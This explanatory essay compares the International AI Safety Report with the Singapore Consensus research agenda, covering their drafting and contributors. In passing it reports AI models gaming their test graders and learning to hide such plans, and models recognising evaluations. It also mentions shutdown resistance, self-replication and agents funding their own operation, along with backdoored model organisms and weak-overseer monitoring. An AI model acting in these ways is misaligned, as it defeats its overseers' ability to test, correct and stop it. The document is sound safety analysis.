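# The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities

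## The two documents and the people who made them

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring scientific review of what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The British government commissioned it in 2023, and about a hundred experts contribute to each edition. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (the Consensus) is a list of technical problems that scientists from several countries agree deserve research. It came out of a conference that the government of Singapore convened in April 2025, and a second conference in May 2026 led to a revised version. The Consensus takes its scope and basic structure from the Report, and some of the same people worked on both.

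Both documents concern general-purpose AI. In the glossary to the Report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define this as AI models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, as opposed to narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI includes chatbots, image generators, robot controllers and AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human oversight. It also includes AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to many different jobs. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) took the term from the Report's first edition and applied it to any system that handles many kinds of task, or that developers could adapt to do so. This leaves out a fair amount of what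 an outsider might expect "AI safety" to cover, such as self-driving cars, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) exclude in the revised Consensus.

### The Report

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries attending agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair the work, which would summarise existing research without recommending policies.

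An interim version came out in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul. The UK government published the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio's team then issued two shorter Key Updates. The second, in November 2025, covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The chair's office announced the second full edition in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in India.

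Each version of the International AI Safety Report has appeared just before a meeting of ministers, which suits a report written mainly for policymakers. Policymakers face what the report calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the first edition's treatment of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio's team narrowed the scope partly to complement the work of the United Nations, which now has its own scientific panel on AI.

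A writing team of more than 30 people drafts the Report under Bengio and, for the 2026 edition, two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The company reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the Report assesses. The writers decide which comments to accept.

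Formal rules for this process date from February 2024. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides, and panel members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules applied only to the first report and its interim version. In both full editions, the contributors write that the independent experts collectively had full discretion over the content, which is a little hard to reconcile with the chair having the final say. Under both descriptions, governments have no veto over the text.

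Britain still plays a large role. It holds the copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. The UK government has committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. It states that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the first edition.

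Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. Nine are in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Switzerland and Ukraine. Another nine are in Asia and the Pacific: China, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. Four are in the Middle East (Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), four in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile) and three in Africa (Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda). The European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also nominated members.

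The United States is missing from that list. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce as the US nominee to the first edition's panel. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list still included an American representative, Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the second edition and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. Its absence probably has little effect on the text, since the panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse policy. It matters more as a signal, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies.

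Both versions of the Consensus describe the Report as "backed" by governments. These governments supported the project and each sent an adviser, but both editions of the Report carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent, or does not necessarily represent, the views of any government that supported it. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 33 governments backed the Report, which is correct only if the EU, the UN and the OECD count as governments alongside 30 countries. The 2026 version of the Consensus gives 29 national governments, the same number that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give for the nominating nations in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

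### The Consensus

After the Paris summit, Singapore's government called its first meeting rather than wait for the Indian summit. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", which the meeting was meant to correct. *Strengthening global AI safety*, written by officials of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean agency behind the project, describes a more practical aim of producing a shared research agenda that identifies the technical areas that most need international attention. The agenda is intended for scientists who might do the research and policymakers who might fund it or build on it.

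An Expert Planning Committee of eight, including Bengio, Tegmark, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, compiled a consultation draft of the Consensus from proposals in the Report and other research agendas. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending the conference, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries met to discuss it on 26 April 2025. The writers revised the text over several rounds in response to written and in-person comments, and Singapore released the result on 8 May. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes itself as a living document that remains open to comment.

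"Consensus" has a fairly loose meaning here. Song and colleagues describe rounds of feedback and a text designed to bring out points of broad agreement. They describe no vote, and no procedure for recording dissent like the footnotes that the British rules allow. The 2025 list of contributors is an unusual mix of staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore. They took part as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything.

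The second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries, and the revised Consensus followed in July. A steering committee of 14 replaced the planning committee. Newcomers included Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The writers updated the 2025 text and sent it to the committee and all participants for comment. Chinese companies are more visible than before, with contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Many Americans took part in both years, but neither contributor list includes anyone with a post in a US federal agency.

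The Consensus also takes its organizing idea, *defence in depth*, from the Report. The term means using several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, others still prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds a filter on what users type, another on what the model produces, and a monitor. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same rewording of a request gets past all of them, the second and third add almost nothing, which is why the glossary definition specifies *independent* safeguards.

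In the Consensus, the layers are areas of research. Song and colleagues sort the field into risk assessment (finding out how likely and severe a harm is), development (building systems that are safer to begin with) and control (monitoring systems after deployment and stepping in when needed). The 2026 version makes societal resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from failures and misuse, a fourth area.

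### Who worked on both

The two projects have separate sponsors and procedures, but their contributor lists overlap, most heavily among the people who planned and drafted the documents. The table lists eight people who contributed to both.

| Person | Role in the Report | Role in the Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, both editions | Planning committee 2025; steering committee 2026 |
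| Sören Mindermann | Scientific Lead 2025; Scientific Adviser to the Chair 2026 | Writing coordinator 2025; lead writer 2026 |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group, both editions | Writing coordinator 2025; lead writer 2026 |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser, both editions | Planning committee 2025; steering committee 2026 |
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser, both editions | Not listed 2025; steering committee 2026 |
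| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser, both editions | Planning committee 2025; steering committee 2026 |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writing group, both editions | Contributor 2025; writing coordinator and secretariat 2026 |
| Stephen Clare | Not listed 2025; lead writer 2026 | Not listed 2025; contributor 2026 |

Mindermann had a smaller role in the second edition than his title suggests. He held the position during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became a consultant to the team.

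The table is incomplete. Dawn Song, who served on both Consensus committees, was a senior adviser to the first edition of the Report, so half of the eight-person planning committee had already worked on the Report. Two of the three chapter leads of the Report's second edition, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, contributed to the 2026 Consensus. Among the government nominees on the Report's panel, Denise Wong of IMDA, Singapore's member, contributed to both versions of the Consensus, and Yi Zeng, China's member, contributed to the first.

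Because of the overlap in contributors, the people drafting the agenda knew the evidence at first hand, but agreement between the two texts is weaker confirmation than it looks. When the Report describes a gap in the science and the Consensus lists the same gap as a priority, both may reflect one group's judgement. The overlap is only partial, however. Tegmark, who sat on both Consensus committees and helped to coordinate the writing in 2025, held no post on either edition of the Report. Many of the Report's most prominent advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, are on neither list of contributors to the Consensus, nor is Prunkl, Clare's fellow lead writer.

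## How the 2025 research agenda drew on the Report

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers only technical research that would make general-purpose AI more trustworthy. It excludes policy research and work that would only make AI more powerful. It lists several dozen topics under risk assessment, development and control, usually with a few sentences on where current methods fall short and what researchers might try next. The Consensus took the frame for this list, and much of the evidence that the problems are real, from the Report. Some of the most ambitious solutions came from other work, some of it by members of the planning committee.

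### What the agenda asks for

Developers and regulators use risk assessments to decide whether a system is fit for release. One method on the list is the uplift study, in which researchers give some participants an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets with a task such as planning a cyberattack. Another topic is infrastructure for outside audits. Ideally, auditors could test a model without direct access to its parameters and without the developer seeing which tests they ran. This is known to be possible, but nobody has settled how much access each kind of test requires. Song and colleagues also call for work on metrology, the science of measurement. A test of whether a model deceives people may instead measure the model's skill at taking tests, and a reassuring score in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use.

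Research on development follows the usual order of safety engineering, which is to specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it does so. Specification is difficult. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its developer scored its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problem. When the developer trained the system not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

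The agenda's research on building AI systems includes safeguards that survive tampering, which matter most for open-weight models because anyone can download and modify their parameters. A few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo the safeguards available in 2025. One proposal for verification is to create "model organisms", the AI counterpart of laboratory mice with an induced disease. Researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger, then check whether a given safety method detects the fault.

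Research on control includes monitoring individual AI systems and intervening in them, as well as keeping track of the many systems in use across society. The 2025 Singapore Consensus also included a short subsection on societal resilience under control.

### The chapter links

Song and colleagues begin each area with a link to one chapter of the Report's first edition. The 2026 version has similar links, but the chapter numbers come from more than one edition.

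| Area of the Consensus | Chapter given in 2025 | Title in the Report's first edition | Chapter given in 2026 | Subject under that number in the second edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3.3 | Risk identification and assessment | 3.3 | Technical safeguards and monitoring |
| Development | 3.4.1 | Training more trustworthy models | 3.4.1 | Open-weight models (3.4) |
| Control | 3.4.2 | Monitoring and intervention | 3.3.2 | Technical safeguards and monitoring (3.3) |
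| Societal resilience | Part of control | None | 3.5 | Building societal resilience |

The 2026 numbers for risk assessment and development still match only the first edition. This is probably an editing slip, and it suggests that the writers revised their 2025 text without restructuring it around the new Report.

The 2025 Consensus links to three chapters of the Report, all from the last part, on technical approaches to managing risk, rather than the long middle part, which covers the risks one by one. This is a sensible choice for a research agenda, since the chapters on safeguards explain which safeguards fail. The Report's chapter on loss of control also ends by referring readers to four chapters on risk management, including the three that the Consensus links to.

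The Consensus cites the Report for findings about particular risks. It does so when it lists the abilities that would help an AI system escape human control, and when it warns that developers often discover dangerous capabilities only after release. These citations give no chapter or page, so readers who want to check a claim have to search a document of more than 200 pages.

### From the evidence dilemma to forecasting methods

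In the first edition, Bengio mentions two arrangements that may ease the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Companies or governments can commit in advance to take specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

Both arrangements depend on someone estimating a risk that has not yet caused harm. The Singapore Consensus restates this dilemma and concludes that researchers need to make more use of prospective risk analysis, the study of harms before they occur. The methods come from fields such as nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control. The Consensus credits its list of methods to the Report, and several of them appear in the Report's table of risk management practices. In a Delphi study, for example, a panel of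 experts answers a series of questionnaires to produce a group judgement. A bow-tie diagram places a hazardous event between its causes and its consequences, which lets analysts separate the barriers that prevent the event from those that limit the damage.

The most quantitative method on the list is probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use. Analysts break an accident into a chain of steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group tries to build a weapon with AI help in a given year, a 1 in 5 chance that it gets past the model's safeguards, and a 1 in 100 chance that it then completes the remaining work. The yearly risk along this path is 1 in 5,000. If the analysts know only that the last probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the yearly risk could be anywhere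 from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, and policymakers might respond quite differently to those two risks.

Nuclear engineers can fill in parts of such a chain from records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI researchers have few comparable records, and Song and colleagues say that current measurements of AI risk lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. So prospective analysis can show policymakers which uncertainties matter most, but for now it leaves much of the dilemma unresolved. In the revised Consensus, Bengio and colleagues repeat the appeal and note that these methods are still not widely used for AI.

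### From disagreement about loss of control to better assessment

The borrowing is easiest to follow for loss of control. The Report defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. People might cede control passively, by handing decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to oversee, or AI systems might actively evade oversight and resist shutdown. In January 2025, experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause this, but they differed widely on whether it might happen within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention.

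Part of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will acquire the necessary abilities. Bengio lists ten candidates, including deception, offensive hacking and self-replication, and reports that tests of OpenAI's o1 model had found rudimentary versions of several. The rest is about whether systems would use such abilities against people. Some mathematical models suggest that sufficiently capable systems would, because most goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere. For example, a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. However, some of these models assume that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely, which Bengio calls wrong. Evidence from real language models had also only begun to appear.

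The chapter closes with a list of evidence gaps. Researchers did not know which abilities would be enough for loss of control, or under what conditions aligning AI systems (making them act as people intend) gets harder as they grow more capable. They also needed more observations of misaligned behaviour in current systems and more realistic mathematical models. Bengio adds that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable, because companies have a financial interest in what they find about their own products. The Report therefore already contained most of a research agenda on loss of control before the Singapore meeting.

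The Singapore Consensus quotes the Report's passage on expert disagreement and infers from it a need for better ways to assess the risk. It keeps Bengio's distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and asks for research on both. It also suggests estimating how often each of the most promising methods of keeping AI under control would succeed. Its example is an MIT study, co-written by Tegmark, of arrangements in which less capable AI systems oversee more capable ones. This approach has an advantage over asking experts for the probability of disaster, because researchers can measure in an experiment how often a weak overseer misses a stronger system's deception. The results may not carry over to systems much more capable than those tested.

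Disagreement about a risk does not automatically justify research on it. Someone who finds loss of control implausible might well prefer to spend the money on harms that are already happening. Song and colleagues point out that heads of AI companies and leading researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that prominent people take the risk seriously, which is a reason to study it, but they represent only one side of the disagreement.

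By 2026 the Report was in its second edition, which kept a chapter on loss of control. It reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This makes loss of control harder to assess, because a system that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

In the revised Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite the second edition on this point and make it a research topic. They give an example from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that the results could not serve as reliable evidence of its alignment. The proposed research includes removing the cues that reveal a test and designing evaluations that are harder to game.

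The section on loss of control no longer mentions expert disagreement, although nothing in it suggests that the experts now agree. It now cites experiments on component abilities, such as whether an AI system can replicate itself or resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues treat these experiments as early evidence about the components, and as of July 2026 they still judge AI capabilities insufficient for a full loss of control. They concede that assessing the risk involves more prediction than measurement.

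The revised Consensus also gives more space to two scenarios that, according to the Report's first edition, researchers had barely studied. In one, people deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems. The revised Consensus mentions projects such as Conway and Moltbook as signs that this is no longer far-fetched, and says that existing agents can earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. In the other, AI systems gradually gain so much economic, cultural and governmental influence that people lose control of their own institutions, even though nobody releases anything dangerous. The 2025 Consensus mentioned this passive loss of control in its definition but said little more about it.

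### What came from elsewhere

Besides the Report, Song and colleagues name 13 other research frameworks as sources. Three come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two from government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST. Most of the others are academic surveys or lists of open problems, such as a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. These sources overlap so much with one another and with the Report that it is impossible to tell which of them put a familiar topic, such as testing models against malicious users, on the agenda.

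Some proposals are easier to trace, such as "guaranteed safety by design", which comes from a 2024 paper led by David Dalrymple, whose co-authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. Developers normally test an AI system on many inputs and hope it behaves as expected on the rest. Dalrymple and his co-authors would instead prove that a system meets its specification, or at least reliably estimate the chance that it does not. One route is to extract an algorithm that a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a computer can verify. Another is to build a formal model of how the system's actions affect the world and prove that, within this model, no action leads to a forbidden outcome. The proof holds only under its assumptions, so it does not cover any route to harm that the model omits. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such methods cannot yet give strong assurances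 about the most capable systems, and the 2026 version repeats this.

"Scientist AI" comes from a paper that Bengio and others released in February 2025, too late for the first edition of the Report, whose writing period ended on 5 December 2024. It would be a non-agentic system, one that estimates probabilities but does not act in the world to achieve goals. If an AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and the agent could go ahead only if that chance was low enough. Song and colleagues cite the Report for the claim that agents pose additional risks, but the remedy comes from Bengio's research programme, and the other participants had the chance to object to it.

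### What the agenda left out

The Report's first edition has chapters on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright and the labour market, but none of these became a numbered topic in the 2025 Consensus. The Consensus lists labour and privacy among the effects that field studies should measure, along with inequality, polarisation, mental health and others. That list could support research on how AI changes employment, but the Consensus proposes no research on helping people who lose their jobs. It also has no topic on discrimination, although its section on balancing different people's preferences comes close. It does not discuss energy use, water use or copyright, and it mentions intellectual property mainly as something developers need to protect during audits.

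The limit to technical research explains much of this. Bengio describes the main challenge on labour as finding flexible policies that can adapt to the effects of AI, and the copyright chapter concerns consent and compensation under laws that differ between countries. Changing a model would not settle either matter. The environment falls outside the scope because more efficient chips, though a technical advance, would not make an AI system's behaviour more trustworthy.

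The omission of bias and privacy is harder to explain. The Report's first edition describes technical methods for reducing bias, which involve trade-offs with accuracy and privacy, and it has a chapter on privacy (3.4.3, "Technical methods for privacy"). That chapter comes directly after the ones that the Consensus links to development and control, but the Consensus does not link to it. A model that leaks personal data or treats people worse because of their race is untrustworthy in the ordinary sense of the word. The drafters also had material to draw on, since one of their 13 frameworks is a 2021 survey of ethical and social risks from language models. A more likely explanation is that they cared more about misuse and loss of control, though they do not say so. The Report's second edition narrowed its scope in much the same way, and of the five subjects only the labour market still has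 a chapter.

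## Should describing risks and setting research priorities be kept apart?

In its November 2023 statement launching the Report, the UK government asked for one document that would both summarize existing research and "identify areas of research priority". It ruled out only policy and regulatory recommendations. The Report now mostly describes the evidence, while the Consensus covers research priorities. The Consensus also excludes policy research.

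One argument for keeping risk descriptions and research priorities apart is that governments need an account of the evidence that they can all trust, whatever policies they favour. Another is that a separate research agenda can go further because it commits no government to anything. Several contributors worry, however, that the division neglects the rules and incentives that determine whether companies use safety research. These positions are partly compatible, and Bengio has put his name to texts that support each.

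### A report that only describes

In the first edition, Bengio writes that the Report's purpose is to provide scientific information for policymakers and that it "does not recommend specific policies". The second edition follows the same rule. Bengio and colleagues want institutions to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk, but leave the choice of action to the institutions.

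The Report's rule against recommending policies makes it easier for governments that regulate AI very differently to support the same text. The European Union regulates general-purpose AI by law, for example, while Britain was still relying on non-statutory measures when the first edition came out. Officials from both can agree that the safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove, even if they disagree about whether to restrict such models. If the Report took a side on restrictions, they would have a reason to bargain over its wording. Readers might also suspect that the evidence had been chosen to suit the advice.

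*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) also makes a practical argument: synthesizing evidence should remain the Report's main purpose because that work already takes many months. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who wrote for both editions, considers the Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He would have NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, form a scientific consensus on policy, and the Report pass on the results. He thinks nobody currently forms such a consensus. The Singapore Consensus does not, because it excludes policy research.

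Bommasani's model is the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, whose authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than votes and record dissent. But the IPCC is an awkward precedent for a strict rule against advice because, as Bommasani recounts, the United Nations set it up in 1988 to prepare "a comprehensive review and recommendations", including possible elements of a climate treaty. Avoiding recommendations also hasn't secured every government's support, since the United States did not back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report.

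Writers who only describe risks still have to choose which ones to describe. Outside criticism of either document seems scarce, but Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raised this point in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a week after the report's first edition appeared. He objected that the report listed risks without discussing how complete the list was or how the risks were chosen. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues are more open about this and explain why they narrowed the scope. The choice is still a judgement about what matters, and governments that care most about bias or privacy might have chosen differently.

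The 2023 mandate also separates the two tasks less strictly than later practice does, because it treats research priorities as part of a summary of the science. Both editions of the report went some way towards naming such priorities. The contributors restructured the first edition to highlight evidence gaps, such as those at the end of the chapter on loss of control. In the second, Bengio and colleagues again aimed to highlight "remaining gaps". They note, for instance, that there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are.

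A funder who knows about a gap in the evidence still has to decide whether to fill it first. To choose between research on scams and research on loss of control, someone has to weigh how much harm each problem could do, how likely the research is to succeed and what it would cost. Neither edition includes this among the aims in its opening pages. Perhaps the plainest statement of a priority in the first edition is in a note that Bengio added after the writing period ended. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and reasoning, and Bengio called evidence on the safety implications "an urgent priority for AI research". The closest thing to a call for research in the second edition is in a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who writes that the evidence gaps "must be addressed alongside innovation".

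The mandate supports the rule against policy advice, but it gives little reason to describe the science and set research priorities in separate documents. The case for a second document therefore has to rest on what that document can do better.

### A separate agenda and what rivals can share

The 2026 Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. Singapore AISI's 2025 text used the looser phrase "builds on". The new wording implies a division of labour, in which the Report summarises what scientists know and the Consensus sets out what they should research next.

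The contributors to the Consensus speak only for themselves, so they can call for particular research without asking a ministry or an employer to defend it. They have also used this freedom to take positions that would be out of place in the Report. In 2026 they wrote that treating AI progress as an adversarial race between global powers serves no nation's population. *Strengthening global AI safety*, written by Singaporean officials, expresses hope that the Consensus's agenda will give governments a common vocabulary, including in Southeast Asia, where ten countries are trying to coordinate their approach to AI.

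The Consensus also relies on *areas of mutual interest*, which in 2025 meant research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. Aviation is the standard example. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general. Bengio and colleagues suggest that companies and countries could pool reports of AI incidents, as aircraft makers do with accident data, and agree on thresholds for unacceptable risk.

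The 2026 definition is weaker. It covers work that developers can collaborate on with "minimal downside risks", but low risk alone does not give them a reason to collaborate. The aviation comparison is also limited, because aircraft makers answer to regulators who investigate crashes and publish what they find, so their cooperation is only partly voluntary. Boeing and Airbus are also commercial rivals, whereas the United States and China worry about each other's military power as well.

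On rivalry between states, the Consensus relies on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Bengio and Mindermann are among its 22 authors, so this is not independent support. The paper's historical cases are closer to AI's situation than Boeing and Airbus are. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Scientists are also freer to cooperate than governments. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, while their governments have cooperated much less.

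Bucknall and colleagues started from four reasons why a state might refuse to cooperate on AI safety:

- Joint research could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the state itself.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in national infrastructure that researchers want to protect from AI-assisted hacking.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

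They then judged four areas of research qualitatively against these risks. They did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area or claim that their list of risks was complete.

Bucknall and colleagues found verification mechanisms suitable for cooperation between rival states. These mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Confirming a claim usually adds little to anyone's capabilities, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what an inspector may see. The Open Skies Treaty similarly lets members fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its security, and a state that helps to design a mechanism could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

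Bucknall and colleagues also considered shared protocols promising, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because these mostly consist of what everyone already knows. The main danger is that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. The paper puts scientific reviews in the same category and cites the Report's interim version as proof that diverse states can coordinate. It also warns that political pressure could co-opt such efforts, which is a good reason to keep policy advice out of the Report.

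Cooperation between rivals on infrastructure and evaluations seemed harder. Researchers can use a shared computing cluster for safety experiments, but someone else could use it to build a harmful system. Evaluators need techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities to find out the worst it can do, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks may also involve sensitive information, though tests for bias or false statements often do not. Bucknall and colleagues stress that these risks don't mean rivals should avoid cooperating in these areas.

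Both versions of the Consensus cite the study for a slightly more hopeful claim, that cooperation could cover certain risk evaluations as well as verification mechanisms and risk-management standards. The word "certain" makes this defensible, but some of the evaluations that the 2026 Consensus treats as most urgent concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. States have the strongest reasons to keep those evaluations to themselves. Mutual interest is therefore a good argument for a shared agenda on verification and incident reporting, but a much weaker one for sharing the tests that governments may want most.

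### If research is not the main bottleneck

The 2025 Consensus described technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. A year later, Bengio and colleagues called them "far from sufficient" and declined to call scientific progress the main bottleneck. Their reason was that some prominent incidents of the past year were of kinds that researchers had predicted and had known for years how to mitigate, but market incentives had not been enough to make companies act.

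It is unclear how many incidents existing methods could have prevented. The conclusion of the 2026 Consensus refers to "some" prominent incidents, while the executive summary says "many" recent ones. The clearest case may be sexual abuse imagery, where Bengio and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main obstacles include standardisation and adoption. They also say models need safeguards that people cannot easily remove, which is still partly a research problem. Better methods would also help with labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, but the largest barrier is getting companies to build them into their products.

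In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that bad incentives also distort the evidence. This affects the Report because its writers can only synthesise what somebody has studied and disclosed. When Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Companies have a reason not to write such things down, since lawyers can use internal warnings against them in court. Other harms get little attention because they are hard to measure or have not happened yet. Engineers neglected safety warnings before the launch that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, partly because it had already flown successfully nine times.

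Casper and colleagues conclude that thin evidence can be a reason to regulate, depending on the kind of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. *Process* rules limit how developers do it, much as a regulator might require nutrition labels. Weak evidence may justify waiting to impose a ban, but it doesn't justify waiting to require information, because policymakers lack that information.

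The paper lists 15 policies of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. According to Casper and colleagues, the European Union had fully adopted more than half of them by February 2025. Britain had only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Developers might object that so much paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. A second objection is that reporting rules could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if the information persuades policymakers that stricter rules are needed, and they see no good reason for withholding information from a democratic society about the products it uses. This is a strong reply to people who say they want policy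 to follow the evidence. The reply about paperwork is less convincing on cost, because a promise that large companies can afford to keep may be expensive for a small one.

Dobbe's criticism also applies to what the two documents leave out. In system safety, the engineering discipline he draws on, safety is a property of a whole system of software, operators, managers and laws, so nobody can build it into a model alone. A medical chatbot that is nearly always right could still be dangerous in a hospital where nobody has time to check its answers. Dobbe finds that the Report acknowledges such factors but still treats safety mainly as a problem for technical solutions. The Report's second edition lists him as an informal reviewer and drops the word "technical" from the title of its part on managing risk, though the two may be unrelated. The Consensus includes research on the safety of organisations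 as systems, which partly addresses his criticism.

An obvious reason to keep policy recommendations out of both documents is that computer scientists have no special authority over policy. An agenda that told governments what to require of companies would also have lost some of its contributors, who include employees of those companies and officials from countries with very different laws. In practice, the 2026 Consensus does not keep strictly to its stated scope. Bengio and colleagues call for stronger incentives and accountability for developers, and ask policymakers to set up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". They also published a companion report on managing AI agents in practice, with sections on existing governance in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

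### Where the views part

The disagreement is more about requests that are partly scientific and partly political than about recommending laws, which even Casper and colleagues do not ask the Report to do. For example, an epidemiologist might write that nobody knows how common an infection is because hospitals do not report it, and then ask for compulsory reporting. Casper and colleagues would make that kind of request, and the 2026 Consensus comes close to doing so. Under the Report's rule, its writers can describe the missing data but have to leave the remedy to governments.

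People also differ on how much to give up for the sake of agreement. If the greatest danger is that American and Chinese scientists stop talking to each other, a modest list of technical topics that both can sign is worth a lot. Dobbe's criticism suggests a different worry, that a technical account of safety will mislead policymakers even if every scientist involved agrees with it.

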